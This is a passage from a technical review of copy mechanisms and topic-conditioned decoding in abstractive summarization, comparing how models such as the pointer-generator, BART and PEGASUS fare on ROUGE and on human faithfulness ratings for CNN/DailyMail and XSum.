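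Bottom-up attention raised ROUGE-1 from 39.12 to 41.22 on CNN/DailyMail and from 45.13 to 47.38 on a corpus of New York Times articles. The share of copied words that also appear in the reference rose from 50.0% to 52.8%. The mask also breaks up long copied passages. In one example, the plain model copied a sentence about Angela Merkel's holiday that included "chemistry professor joachim sauer", and the masked model left that phrase out. The mask compresses the text rather than paraphrasing it, and the share of summary words not in the article fell from 2.2% to 0.5%.

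The tagger needs little training data. With a tagger trained on 1,000 New York Times sentences, a summarizer trained on CNN/DailyMail improved from 25.63 to 30.62 ROUGE-1 on New York Times articles. Training the tagger and summarizer together worked less well, and a version that multiplied the attention weights by $q_i$ during training reached only 38.45 ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail.

None of these figures measures faithfulness, which human annotators rated only in later work. A summary can score well on ROUGE-1 without being grammatical. Gehrmann and colleagues strung together the words that the tagger scored highest and got a ROUGE-1 score of 42.0, higher than the full system's, with output such as "a man food his first hamburger wrongfully for 36 years".

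### Copying in Transformers

A recurrent decoder of this kind has one set of attention weights per step, while a Transformer decoder has many because each layer contains several attention heads, each with its own weights. In a variant called CopyTransformer, Gehrmann and colleagues used the weights of one randomly chosen cross-attention head as the copy distribution. The choice can be arbitrary because training then adapts that head to copying. With bottom-up masking, CopyTransformer scored 40.96 ROUGE-1, about the same as the recurrent model. Xu and colleagues instead combined all the heads of the last decoder layer.

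Goodman, Lan and Soricut (2019), in *Multi-stage Pretraining for Abstractive Summarization*, also use a single head, but they mix logits instead of probabilities:

$$z'_{t,w} = p_{\text{gen}}\, z_{t,w} + (1 - p_{\text{gen}}) \sum_{i:\,w_i = w} e_{t,i}, \qquad P(w) = \text{softmax}(z'_t)_w$$

Here $e_{t,i}$ is the head's raw attention score for source token $i$. For a word that isn't in the source, the sum is zero.

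Suppose the raw scores in the Walsall example are 3.0 for "Leahy", 2.1 for "Falkirk" and 0.5 for each of the other three words. The usual attention weights are then 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05. With $p_{\text{gen}} = 0.5$, the mixed logits are 2.0 for "Leahy", 1.3 for "Falkirk", 1.0 for "Paddy" and 0.75 for "defender", which give probabilities of 0.46, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.13.

The results look similar to the pointer-generator's, but the two formulas behave differently. When a model adds probabilities, strong support from either the vocabulary or the attention is enough to make a word likely. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a word with a very low vocabulary logit stays unlikely even if it gets most of the attention. Logit mixing also depends on the size of the raw attention scores. Lowering all five by 2 would leave the attention weights and the pointer-generator's output unchanged,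 but under logit mixing "Leahy" and "Paddy" would tie at 0.30.

Goodman and colleagues chose logits because they simplify the training loss, and they do not compare the two formulas directly.

### Links between source words

To estimate which words are important, Xu and colleagues use the encoder's self-attention, the weights with which source tokens draw on one another. Their model, SAGCopy, treats these weights as links in a network and gives each source word a centrality score $r_i$. One version adds up the weights on a word's outgoing links. Another adds up the incoming ones, and can repeat the calculation so that links from central words count for more. The score then enters the formula for the copy distribution:

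$$a_{t,i} = \text{softmax}_i\left(\frac{(W_s s_t)^\top (W_h h_i + w_p r_i)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $w_p$ is learned. An extra training loss penalizes the model if its copying, averaged over the whole summary, differs from the distribution of centrality scores.

Xu and colleagues built SAGCopy on MASS, a pretrained sequence-to-sequence model. SAGCopy scored 42.53 ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 41.71 for ordinary copying, and 38.86 on Gigaword headlines, compared with 38.53. Judges who compared 100 pairs of headlines preferred SAGCopy for covering important content in 20.7% of cases and ordinary copying in 13.7%, but they did not rate faithfulness.

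Centrality measures how much a word matters in general, but it doesn't indicate which word should come next. Song, Zhao and Liu (2018) had already used grammar to help choose the next word in *Structure-Infused Copy Mechanisms for Abstractive Summarization*. They give the example of a summarizer that dropped the main verb of the source sentence and produced the headline "alaska father who was too drunk to drive". In one version of their model, attention to "father" at earlier steps raises the weight of its verb, "had".

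Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn to Copy from the Copying History*, do something similar without a grammatical parser. Their model, CoCoNet, passes on part of the previous step's copy distribution $b_{t-1}$ to related words:

$$b_{t,i} = g_t\, a_{t,i} + (1 - g_t) \sum_j b_{t-1,j}\, \text{rel}_t(j,i)$$

The relatedness of two source words, $\text{rel}_t(j,i)$, combines the encoder's self-attention between them with a term that increases as they get closer together. Suppose the source contains "a red Honda", the model has just copied "red" with weight 0.9, and the relatedness of "red" to "Honda" is 0.6. "Honda" then gets a weight of $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ from "red" alone. At each step, the network computes the balance $g_t$ between this weight and ordinary attention. If the ordinary attention weight of "Honda" is 0.20 and $g_t$ is 0.5, its copy weight is 0.37.

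In one example, someone in a chat has crashed into a red Honda that looks like Mike's car. BART's summary said that someone crashed into Mike's own car, while CoCoNet correctly copied the full description. But the average gain on CNN/DailyMail was small. BART scored 44.12 ROUGE-1, BART with ordinary copying 44.26 and CoCoNet 44.39. Additional pretraining on text with a lot of copying raised CoCoNet's score to 44.50. Human raters scored only informativeness and readability, so the evidence that CoCoNet is more faithful is this one example.

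### Supervising the decision to copy

Better attention weights don't help much if the model chooses to generate when it should copy. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism*, therefore train $p_{\text{gen}}$ directly. Their force-copy method adds this loss at each step:

$$L_{\text{gen}} = \begin{cases} -\log(1 - p_{\text{gen}}) & \text{if the next reference word is in the source} \\ -\log p_{\text{gen}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

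Two more losses separately train the vocabulary distribution and the attention weights to predict the reference word. A second variant, force-copy-unk, trains the model to copy only if the word is in the source and missing from the vocabulary. If the reference continues with "Leahy", which is in the vocabulary, force-copy pushes $p_{\text{gen}}$ towards 0 and force-copy-unk pushes it towards 1.

On CNN/DailyMail, the average weight on copying was 0.773 for a plain pointer-generator, 0.848 for force-copy and 0.018 for force-copy-unk. ROUGE-1 favored the variant that hardly copied, with 38.66, 38.76 and 39.31 respectively. Human judges ranked the variants the other way round for factual consistency with the article. Three judges compared summaries of 50 articles:

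| Comparison | First more factual | Second more factual | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force-copy vs. pointer-generator | 16.0% | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| Pointer-generator vs. force-copy-unk | 20.7% | 11.3% | 68.0% |
| Force-copy vs. force-copy-unk | 28.7% | 2.0% | 69.3% |

This is fairly direct evidence that more copying makes summaries more faithful on CNN/DailyMail, and that ROUGE scores can fail to reflect this. The extra copying also made the summaries less original. In force-copy's summaries, 12.4% of the four-word sequences were new, compared with 16.9% for the pointer-generator.

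### Copying whole phrases and names

*PROM* (Ma, Gong et al., 2023) trains BART to copy phrases. It labels every source token that belongs to a two-word sequence also found in the reference summary. This picks out names and set phrases and excludes most isolated function words. A small layer on top of the encoder learns to predict these labels. The model combines the predictions with the cross-attention weights to get the copy distribution, then mixes that with the vocabulary distribution as a pointer-generator does. ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail was 43.79 for BART, 44.11 for BART with an ordinary pointer-generator and 44.47 for PROM.

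Ma and colleagues also measured faithfulness with FactCC, a classifier trained to detect conflicts between a summary and its source. PROM scored 57.39, against 50.98 for PEGASUS. The PEGASUS figure comes from another paper, so the fairer comparison is with the BART they trained themselves, which scored 53.70. That gain of 3.7 points is hard to interpret, because a publicly released BART, also trained on CNN/DailyMail, scored 49.90, which is 3.8 points below theirs.

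The human comparison suggests a smaller effect. Three annotators each judged 50 pairs of summaries. They found PROM more faithful than BART in 35 judgments (23.3%) and less faithful in 31 (20.7%), and the other 56% were ties. Ma and colleagues call this a significant win, but a difference of four judgments could easily be chance.

Their XSum results are for a version of PROM that was not trained on XSum summaries. They report ROUGE scores and an overall quality rating by ChatGPT, neither of which measures faithfulness. The closest thing to a faithfulness test for these newer copy modules appears to be in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (Xiao and Carenini, 2022), which covers only names.

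SpanCopy adds a module to PEGASUS that copies a whole named entity, such as "Royal Marine", in one step. It averages the encoder's vectors for the entity's tokens, scores the average against the decoder state, and puts all the entities into the same softmax as the vocabulary. Xiao and Carenini counted how many of the entities in each model's summaries also occur in the article.

| | PEGASUS | SpanCopy |
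|---|---|---|
| All of XSum: entities found in the article | 41.2% | 41.9% |
| All of XSum: ROUGE-1 | 46.65 | 46.23 |
| Filtered XSum: entities found in the article | 77.3% | 84.3% |
| Filtered XSum: ROUGE-1 | 43.01 | 44.23 |

The filtered version keeps only the pairs in which every entity in the reference summary occurs in the article, about a fifth of the training data. The copy module clearly helps on this version but makes almost no difference on the full dataset, probably because only 39.9% of the entities in the full dataset's reference summaries occur in the articles. The share is similar in both models' summaries, which suggests that the models have learned from the references how often to include entities that aren't in the article. The measure ignores what a summary says about the entities, so "Walsall have signed Falkirk" would get a perfect score.

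### Why pretrained models dropped copy modules

BART, PEGASUS and most later summarizers have no copy module, partly because they read and write pieces of words. Early copy mechanisms mainly dealt with names outside a fixed vocabulary, but a model that can write "Lea" and then "hy" doesn't need "Leahy" in its vocabulary.

The other reason is that ordinary cross-attention learns to copy. Cao and Wang (2021), in *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, checked which source word each of BART's attention heads weighted most heavily at each step. In the top layers, it was often the word BART was about to write. The lower layers gave more weight to other important words. They found similar patterns on XSum. Once the vector for "Leahy" dominates the context vector, the network only has to learn to give "Leahy" a high logit. BART gets a lot of practice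 at copying in pretraining, because the task is to restore damaged text and much of the correct output is already in the input.

An added copy module therefore has little left to contribute, as the ROUGE-1 scores on CNN/DailyMail show:

| Model | Without copying | With ordinary copying |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (See et al.) | 31.33 | 36.44 |
| Transformer without pretraining (Goodman et al.) | 39.20 | 39.43 |
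| Transformer initialized from BERT (Goodman et al.) | 40.67 | 40.78 |
| MASS (Xu et al.) | 41.38 | 41.71 |
| BART (Li et al.) | 44.12 | 44.26 |
| BART (Ma et al.) | 43.79 | 44.11 |

The second row suggests that pretraining is not the main cause, since Goodman and colleagues' Transformer gained only 0.23 points from copying even when it started from random weights. That model used word pieces. Word pieces and the Transformer design probably account for most of the change, although the copy formulas in the table also differ.

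Choosing the right content can still help a pretrained model. Cao and Wang used a tagger to hide unimportant source words from some of BART's attention heads, much like bottom-up attention but without a copy distribution. ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail rose from 44.19 to 45.54, and ROUGE-2 on XSum went from 22.30 to 22.31. In a human comparison of 50 summary pairs, the masked model was more faithful in 10.0% of judgments, less faithful in 7.3%, and tied in the rest.

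The real article about Leahy shows why better copying can help so little on XSum. PEGASUS got his surname right without a copy module, and the article contained no first name to copy.

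## How copying models fare on extreme summaries

A copy mechanism can only supply words from the article, but models trained on XSum learn to write many words that don't appear there. Maynez and colleagues measured how often summaries from such models, including a pointer-generator, contain errors.

### The 2020 annotation study

The evaluation covered 500 articles drawn at random from the XSum test set, with five summaries of each: the reference and the outputs of four systems. Of these systems, only the pointer-generator has a copy mechanism. TCONVS2S is a convolutional network that also receives information about the article's topics. TRANS2S is a Transformer trained from random weights, and BERTS2S is a Transformer of the same size that starts from BERT's weights.

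Three trained annotators read each summary alongside its article, marked every span that the article does not support, and labeled each one intrinsic or extrinsic. In the table, a summary counts as hallucinated only if all three marked at least one word in common. The figures are percentages of the 500 summaries, and a summary can contain both kinds of hallucination.

| | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Either | Faithful | Faithful or factual |
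|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 63.3 | 19.9 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| TCONVS2S | 71.5 | 17.7 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| TRANS2S | 68.1 | 19.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| BERTS2S | 64.1 | 16.9 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| Reference summaries | 73.1 | 7.4 | 76.9 | 23.1 | – |

The last column adds summaries that go beyond the article but that all three annotators judged true, after checking sources such as Wikipedia.

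The pointer-generator has the fewest extrinsic hallucinations and the most intrinsic ones, as one would expect from the mixture formula. In the Walsall example, with $p_{\text{gen}}$ at its XSum average of 0.828, copying lowers the probability of "Paddy" from 0.46 to 0.38 and raises that of "Falkirk" from 0.10 to 0.13.

But most of the differences between systems are too small to rely on. Maynez and colleagues compared all pairs at the 1% significance level. For intrinsic hallucinations, the references differed significantly from every system, but no two systems differed significantly from each other, so the study does not establish that copying causes more of them. For extrinsic hallucinations, the pointer-generator did significantly better than TCONVS2S and the references, but not BERTS2S, which was 0.8 points (four summaries) behind. They report no test for the share of faithful summaries,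 where BERTS2S leads the pointer-generator by 2.2 points (11 summaries). The systems also differ in much more than copying, so even a significant difference could not be attributed to copying alone.

Counting summaries also doesn't show how much of each one is wrong. The pointer-generator's unsupported spans averaged 8.5 words, and BERTS2S's averaged 6.1. Maynez and colleagues counted 12,075 words of extrinsic hallucination for the pointer-generator and 9,302 for BERTS2S, or about eight and six words per summary for each annotator. The pointer-generator's summaries were also incoherent about twice as often (20.3% against 9.5%). So on XSum, a pretrained model without a copy mechanism did at least as well as the copying model, and by some measures clearly better.

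### What the reference summaries teach

The references were no more faithful than the systems' summaries, with unsupported content in 76.9% of them. Nearly all of this content is extrinsic, as one would expect, since each reference is the article's own opening sentence. Some of the rest is intrinsic only in a technical sense. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, a journalist may still write "President Obama", and the annotators would mark it as intrinsic.

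A model trained on these pairs learns to add details, such as the footballer's first name, as the journalists did, but without the reporting behind them. Maynez and colleagues assumed the journalists' additions were true and did not have them checked. The systems added unsupported content about as often as the journalists did, but judging by the last column of the table, this content was seldom true.

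The similar rates don't prove that the references cause the hallucinations, since a weak model might hallucinate anyway. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 summarized XSum articles in one sentence, and annotators rated 97% of the summaries faithful. When the prompt also included five XSum articles with their reference summaries, the figure fell to 77%. The model's weights were the same, so the examples must have caused the drop. Five examples from CNN/DailyMail made almost no difference (99% without them, 98% with them). The annotators rated only 37% of XSum's references faithful, against 84% of CNN/DailyMail's.

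PEGASUS, trained on all of XSum, scored 57% in the same study, making it less faithful than the prompted model but more faithful than the references it had learned from. A model therefore does not simply reproduce the error rate of its training data.

Scoring against the references adds to the problem. For *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), annotators corrected the factual errors in a system's XSum summaries. The corrections were mostly light, and the corrected summaries had a ROUGE-1 of 75.8 against the uncorrected ones. But their ROUGE-1 against the references was 40.3, down from 48.0 before correction, so a researcher who chose between the two sets by ROUGE would pick the one with the errors.

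XL-Sum, another dataset scraped from the web, has the same weakness. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) reports that its references are significantly less accurate than summaries that people wrote for the purpose. One remedy is to filter out the worst article-summary pairs, and SpanCopy's results on filtered XSum suggest that copying works much better afterwards.

### The same copying model on two datasets

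Durmus and colleagues had people rate summaries from both XSum and CNN/DailyMail, so one design can be compared under two kinds of training data. For each model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 summary sentences, and five annotators judged whether each made sense. They then took 200 of the meaningful sentences and asked whether the article supported them. The faithfulness score is the average percentage of annotators who answered yes.

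| | CNN/DailyMail: faithfulness | CNN/DailyMail: new three-word sequences | XSum: faithfulness | XSum: new three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 70.05 | 7.4% | 40.33 | 91.3% |
| Bottom-up attention | 64.17 | 22.4% | – | – |
| TCONVS2S | – | – | 38.96 | 95.1% |
| BERTSUM | 95.03 | 23.1% | 60.54 | 91.4% |

(The shares of new sequences are for all test summaries, not only the rated sentences.)

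BERTSUM, which has a BERT-based encoder and no copy mechanism, produces XSum summaries with the same share of new three-word sequences as the pointer-generator's. But on CNN/DailyMail, the pointer-generator copies almost everything from the article. The training data therefore largely determines how much a model copies, with or without a copy mechanism. This agrees with the high generation probability Wilber and colleagues measured on XSum.

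Faithfulness also depends on more than how much new wording a summary uses. At the same level of novelty, BERTSUM scores 20 points higher than the pointer-generator, presumably because its pretrained encoder represents the article better.

The CNN/DailyMail scores exclude every sentence that was an exact copy or a substring of a source sentence. Durmus and colleagues reasoned that such sentences are very likely to be faithful, and they wanted to study the harder cases. Copies and substrings make up 69.6% of the pointer-generator's sentences, so its score of 70.05 describes only the remaining 30.4%.

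A rough correction is to assume that all the omitted sentences are faithful. The pointer-generator's score then becomes 69.6 + 0.304 × 70.05, or about 91. The same calculation gives about 73 for bottom-up attention, which copies fewer whole passages, and 96 for BERTSUM. The XSum scores stay the same because none of the models produced a copy or substring on that dataset. With this correction, the pointer-generator's score drops by about 50 points between datasets rather than 30, and BERTSUM's lead over it on CNN/DailyMail shrinks from 25 points to about 5.

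The assumption is slightly generous, because a copied sentence can mislead when the model cuts it short. Still, the corrected figures agree fairly well with separate annotations in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, which give the share of summaries with at least one error. If a CNN/DailyMail summary has three sentences and errors occur independently, the corrected scores imply errors in 25% of the pointer-generator's summaries and 61% of the bottom-up model's, compared with 26% and 62% in the annotations. The estimate for BERTSUM is too low, at 12% compared with 23%.

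The same annotations include a recurrent summarizer without a copy mechanism. Of its CNN/DailyMail summaries, 74% contained an error, nearly three times the pointer-generator's rate. On XSum, the pointer-generator's rate was over 96%. Evidently, a copy mechanism can prevent many errors when the reference summaries stay close to the article, but far fewer when they don't.

### Why error rates differ between studies

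The XSum summaries in FRANK came from Maynez and colleagues' study, but the error rates reported in FRANK are higher. The pointer-generator's error rate was 75.3% in the original study and over 96% in FRANK, while BERTS2S's was 73.1% and 83%, respectively.

Different counting rules explain at least part of this. Maynez and colleagues required all three annotators to mark the same word. In FRANK, a majority was enough, and a sentence too ungrammatical to understand also counted as an error. Counting these sentences probably raises the pointer-generator's error rate most, because many of its XSum summaries were incoherent.

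Some of the difference arises because the studies judged the same summaries differently. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, merged nine sets of annotations into a benchmark called AggreFact. They found 98 summaries with opposite verdicts in FRANK and in the annotations by Maynez and colleagues, and decided each case themselves. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than comparing them across studies. Both studies rank BERTS2S above the pointer-generator, but their estimates of its advantage range from about 2 to 13 points.

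### How source words become false claims

FRANK's annotators sorted errors into seven types. On XSum, the most common were "out of article" errors, or extrinsic hallucinations, and entity errors, where a statement names the wrong person or thing, as in "Walsall have signed Falkirk". On CNN/DailyMail, the most common were entity errors and coreference errors, such as a "he" that refers to the wrong person or to nobody. The annotators found no coreference errors on XSum, where one-sentence summaries leave little room for them.

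The pointer-generator's summary of the Zac Goldsmith article has several problems. It begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London" and ends with a garbled phrase about electing a Conservative MP.

The words "Goldsmith", "UKIP", "London" and "mayor" all appear in the article. It mentions UKIP, a rival party, because Goldsmith hoped to win over some of its supporters. He had been chosen as a candidate for mayor, not elected. A copy mechanism can transfer "UKIP" into the summary but not the party's relation to Goldsmith, so the decoder has to supply one, and here it wrote "leader". UKIP's leader at the time was Nigel Farage, so the decoder had probably learned to write "Nigel" after "UKIP leader" and then copied the surname from the article.

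This summary scores 45.7 on ROUGE-1 because so many of its words match the reference. The TCONVS2S summary, which makes the much milder error of calling Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", scores 50.0, and the fully faithful BERTS2S summary scores 66.7.

A model can make this kind of error using only material from the article. Durmus and colleagues quote an article about the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898 and died a few weeks after her 117th birthday. The bottom-up model, which also copies, gave her birth date as the date of her death, writing that she "has died on March 5, 1898". Masking unimportant words would not have helped, because the date and the death are both important.

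Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, looked for the same problem in models without a copy mechanism. They examined 100 of BART's XSum summaries by hand and classed 60% of the errors as extrinsic and 40% as intrinsic. They attribute many of the intrinsic errors to XSum's training summaries, which combine information from distant parts of an article and lead the model to do the same. One example is "Paul Telstra", which merges the names of the lawyer Paul Anastassiou and the phone company Telstra.

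On CNN/DailyMail they found mostly intrinsic errors, which arose when a model shortened a sentence or fused two. In one summary, two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were actually in a hospital after a trip there.

The balance between extrinsic and intrinsic errors depends on what annotators count. Of the XSum summaries corrected in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, 58.8% originally had an extrinsic error and 22.0% an intrinsic one. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) examined only names, dates, numbers and similar entities in BART's XSum summaries, and found that just 6% of the unsupported entities were intrinsic errors. This suggests that most intrinsic errors are in what a summary says about its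 entities rather than in the entities themselves.

### Can a decoder attend to the source and still be wrong?

Copy mechanisms rely on attention to choose which source word to copy. If unfaithful summaries came mainly from a decoder that had stopped attending to the source, they should be detectable from its attention weights. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) tested this in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, using a measure that had worked for machine translation.

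Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. The measure compares the decoder's attention with a uniform distribution, which gives every source token the same weight. For a source of $n$ tokens, the distance is

$$W_1(a_t, u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \sum_{j=1}^{i} \left(a_{t,j} - \frac{1}{n}\right) \right|$$

In the Walsall example, the attention weights in source order are 0.60, 0.05, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05, and the uniform weight is 0.20. The running sums of attention exceed those of the uniform distribution by 0.40, 0.25, 0.30, 0.15 and 0, which add up to a distance of 1.10 token positions. A larger distance means the decoder concentrates on a particular part of the source.

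In German-to-English translation, the measure ranked an output that had nothing to do with the source as more suspicious than a correct one 94% of the time. In these cases, the decoder had typically stayed fixed on a few irrelevant tokens. For translations that were only partly detached from the source, the figure fell to 63%.

It was poor at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. On 1,116 summaries from AggreFact, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) was 57.2% for CNN/DailyMail and 57.6% for XSum, where guessing would give 50%. MiniCheck, a classifier trained to check claims against documents, reached 69.9% and 74.3%. The 57% figures are somewhat inflated because Onyshchuk and colleagues chose the decision threshold on the test data.

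Their explanation is that a summarizer can attend to the right words and then misuse them. The measure would miss this in the Walsall example. The distance at this step is 1.10 whether the decoder then writes "Leahy", "Falkirk" or "Paddy", because the attention weights are computed before the word is chosen.

The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The measure records how concentrated the attention is, not whether it falls on the relevant words, so a decoder that concentrated on the wrong sentence could also go undetected. Onyshchuk and colleagues also took the attention weights from T5 models, whereas AggreFact collects summaries from many systems, so most of the weights don't come from the model that made the error. The summary about the world's oldest person is simpler evidence that finding the right source words is not enough.

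### Unsupported but true

Tying a decoder strictly to the source would also remove correct additions. How much this would harm the summaries depends on how often unsupported content is true, and estimates from the two main studies differ widely.

Maynez and colleagues write that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Across their four systems, annotators confirmed only about 6% of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations as true. The share was about 10% for BERTS2S and 3.5% for the pointer-generator.

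Cao and colleagues labeled 2,838 entities in 800 of BART's XSum summaries:

| | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and not confirmed as true | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 55 | 1.9% |

By this count, about half of the extrinsic hallucinations were true. BART is a stronger model than BERTS2S and probably knows more, but the two studies also counted differently. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so a summary with a correct "2016" was still judged false if it also contained a wrong name. They also required all three annotators to agree that a summary was true. Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately and did not look at invented events, which are less likely to be true by luck than a first name or a job title. The two results are compatible, since many of the added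 details are right but few summaries that add details are entirely right.

One of BART's summaries refers to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" where the article has only "Mr Juncker". The added title and first name are correct, and a reader who doesn't know who Juncker is would want them. A decoder restricted to names in the article would have to leave them out.

Much of this knowledge seems to come from XSum itself. Cao and colleagues trained two versions of a model to fill in a missing entity, one on XSum and the other on CNN/DailyMail. The XSum version gave a high probability to many of the true but unsupported entities, while the CNN/DailyMail version gave them a low one. The entities with the largest gap also appeared more often in similar XSum articles and summaries than in similar CNN/DailyMail ones. So the training that teaches a model to guess also teaches it some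 of the right answers, at least for people who are often in the news, such as Juncker, but not a left-back moving from Falkirk to Walsall.

BART often gives correct background knowledge a higher probability than it gives errors, even though neither can be inferred from the article. *CLIFF* (2021) gives the example of a BART summary about "Manchester United captain Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City", where "Wayne" is correct background knowledge and "Manchester City" is an error.

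Cao and colleagues built a classifier on the same idea. It compares an entity's probability with and without the article and also checks whether the entity occurs there. Its judgments of whether an entity was true were correct in 91.0% of cases, compared with 81.3% for the occurrence check alone. When they penalized a summarizer in training for entities that the classifier considered false, the share of entities missing from the article fell from 42.0% to 37.2%, and the share classed as true background rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. The increase in true background is less convincing because the classifier that set the penalty also did the scoring. A separate automatic measure of support from the article also improved, from 34.6 to 37.3, while ROUGE-1 fell by half a point.

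Checking against the source alone can also make careful human writers look unreliable. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five current models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On research papers summarized for the general public, the human summaries scored 0.689 for support from the paper alone, while the models averaged 0.741. When web sources also counted as evidence, the human summaries scored higher than the models' because their writers had added correct explanations that were not in the papers. On the four other datasets, the human summaries scored higher even when only the source counted. A strict source rule is therefore most misleading for summaries whose readers need background that the document leaves out.

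## How focus attention raises the scores of topical words

Many words in XSum's reference summaries are not in the articles, so a decoder cannot copy them. Some are still easy to predict from the article's subject. A report about a left-back changing clubs makes "defender" and "signed" likely and "inflation" very unlikely. Topic-conditioned summarizers raise the probability of words that suit the document's topic, whether or not the document contains them.

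Focus attention, or FAME, raises the scores of topical words by using the source text to compute a bias for every vocabulary token and adding that bias to the token's logit. Earlier systems took the topic from a separate model.

### Summarizers with a separate topic model

Most of these systems use latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that groups words that often occur in the same documents. A topic in LDA is a probability distribution over words, and a document is a mixture of topics. In XSum articles, Narayan and colleagues found one topic that included "charge", "court", "murder" and "police", and another with "party", "poll", "vote" and "election".

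Their summarizer, TCONVS2S, receives the topics as extra numbers in its input. It uses 512 topics, so each article has a vector $t_D$ of 512 topic weights and each word $i$ has a similar vector $t'_i$. The encoder's input for the word is

$$e_i = [\,m_i + p_i \,;\; t'_i \otimes t_D\,]$$

where $m_i$ is the word's learned vector, $p_i$ is a vector for its position, the semicolon joins two vectors end to end, and $\otimes$ multiplies them entry by entry. The multiplication helps with ambiguous words. Suppose "court" belongs 80% to a crime topic and 20% to a sports topic, and the article is 10% crime and 90% sport. The products are 0.08 for crime and 0.18 for sport, which points to the tennis kind of court. The decoder's input includes $t_D$ at every step.

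The topic vectors raised ROUGE-1 on XSum from 31.27 to 31.89. They made a larger difference when people answered questions about 50 articles using only the summaries. Readers of summaries from TCONVS2S, the network with topic vectors, got 46% right, compared with 31% for the same network without them and 21% for the pointer-generator. The questions came from the reference summaries, so the result shows that TCONVS2S included more of the important information, but it doesn't show whether the rest of each summary was true. Maynez and colleagues' annotators later found unsupported content in most TCONVS2S summaries.

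*A Reinforced Topic-Aware Convolutional Sequence-to-Sequence Model for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2018) describes a similar network. It gives the most typical words of each LDA topic a second, topical vector, which the network uses when calculating attention.

Ailem, Zhang and Sha (2019), in *Topic Augmented Generator for Abstractive Summarization*, bring in the topic at the output instead. Their model extends the pointer-generator with a third distribution:

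$$P(w) = \lambda_t\, P_{\text{PG}}(w) + (1-\lambda_t)\, q(w)$$

Here $P_{\text{PG}}$ is the pointer-generator's usual mixture, and $q$ gives high probability to words that match the article's mix of 100 LDA topics. The network computes the weight $\lambda_t$ at each step. This is meant to admit words that are "exogenous" to the article but fit its subject. In the Walsall example, suppose $q$ gives 0.70 to "defender" and 0.05 to "Leahy", and $\lambda_t$ is 0.8. The probability of "defender" then rises from 0.14 to 0.25, and that of "Leahy" falls from 0.38 to 0.32.

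A drawback is that $q$ stays the same for the whole summary. It gives "defender" the same weight after "Walsall" as after "Walsall have signed", and the model can only adjust for this by changing $\lambda_t$.

On CNN/DailyMail, adding topics raised ROUGE-1 from 39.12 to 40.06 when both models used coverage. The model with topics did better on 5,888 of the 11,490 test articles, or about 51%. Its summaries were also closer to the articles' topics than the reference summaries were, but this is expected because the model draws words from those topics, and it is weak evidence of accuracy.

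A later variant changes the attention weights and leaves the logits alone. Bahrainian, Jaggi and Eickhoff (2023), in *Controllable Topic-Focused Abstractive Summarization*, average the ordinary cross-attention weights with weights that depend on a topic score $\tau_i$ for each source word:

$$a'_{t,i} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(a_{t,i} + \text{softmax}(\tau)_i\big)$$

A small separate network predicts the topic scores from the article's word counts, both when the summarizer is training and when it is in use. This network learns beforehand from the LDA topics of the reference summaries. The summarizer gains no parameters. If the topical weights in the Walsall example are 0.30 for each of the three names and 0.05 each for "leaves" and "for", the weight on "Leahy" falls from 0.60 to 0.45, and the weight on "Walsall" rises from 0.05 to 0.18. The new weights change the context vector but don't directly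 raise the logit of any vocabulary token.

The paper describes $\tau$ as word probabilities, but most of these would be close to zero, and softmax would turn them into almost equal weights. The method can favor topical words only if the separate network outputs raw scores with a wider range instead.

The reported gains are nevertheless fairly large. The topical model scored 47.67 ROUGE-1 on XSum, compared with 45.14 for BART. Three judges also rated the faithfulness of 100 CNN/DailyMail summaries from 1 to 5, giving the topical model an average of 4.62 and BART an average of 4.18. Bahrainian and colleagues did not repeat the rating on XSum. By contrast, Ailem and colleagues had found in early experiments that adding topics to the attention mechanism of their recurrent model made very little difference.

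### From source tokens to a focus bias

Aralikatte and colleagues train the summarizer itself to predict which words suit the document, instead of using LDA. Their method, FAME, starts from the encoder's vector $h_i$ for each source token $x_i$.

1. It computes a score for every vocabulary token from each source token:

$$t_{x_i} = \text{gelu}(h_i W_1)\, W_2\, E$$

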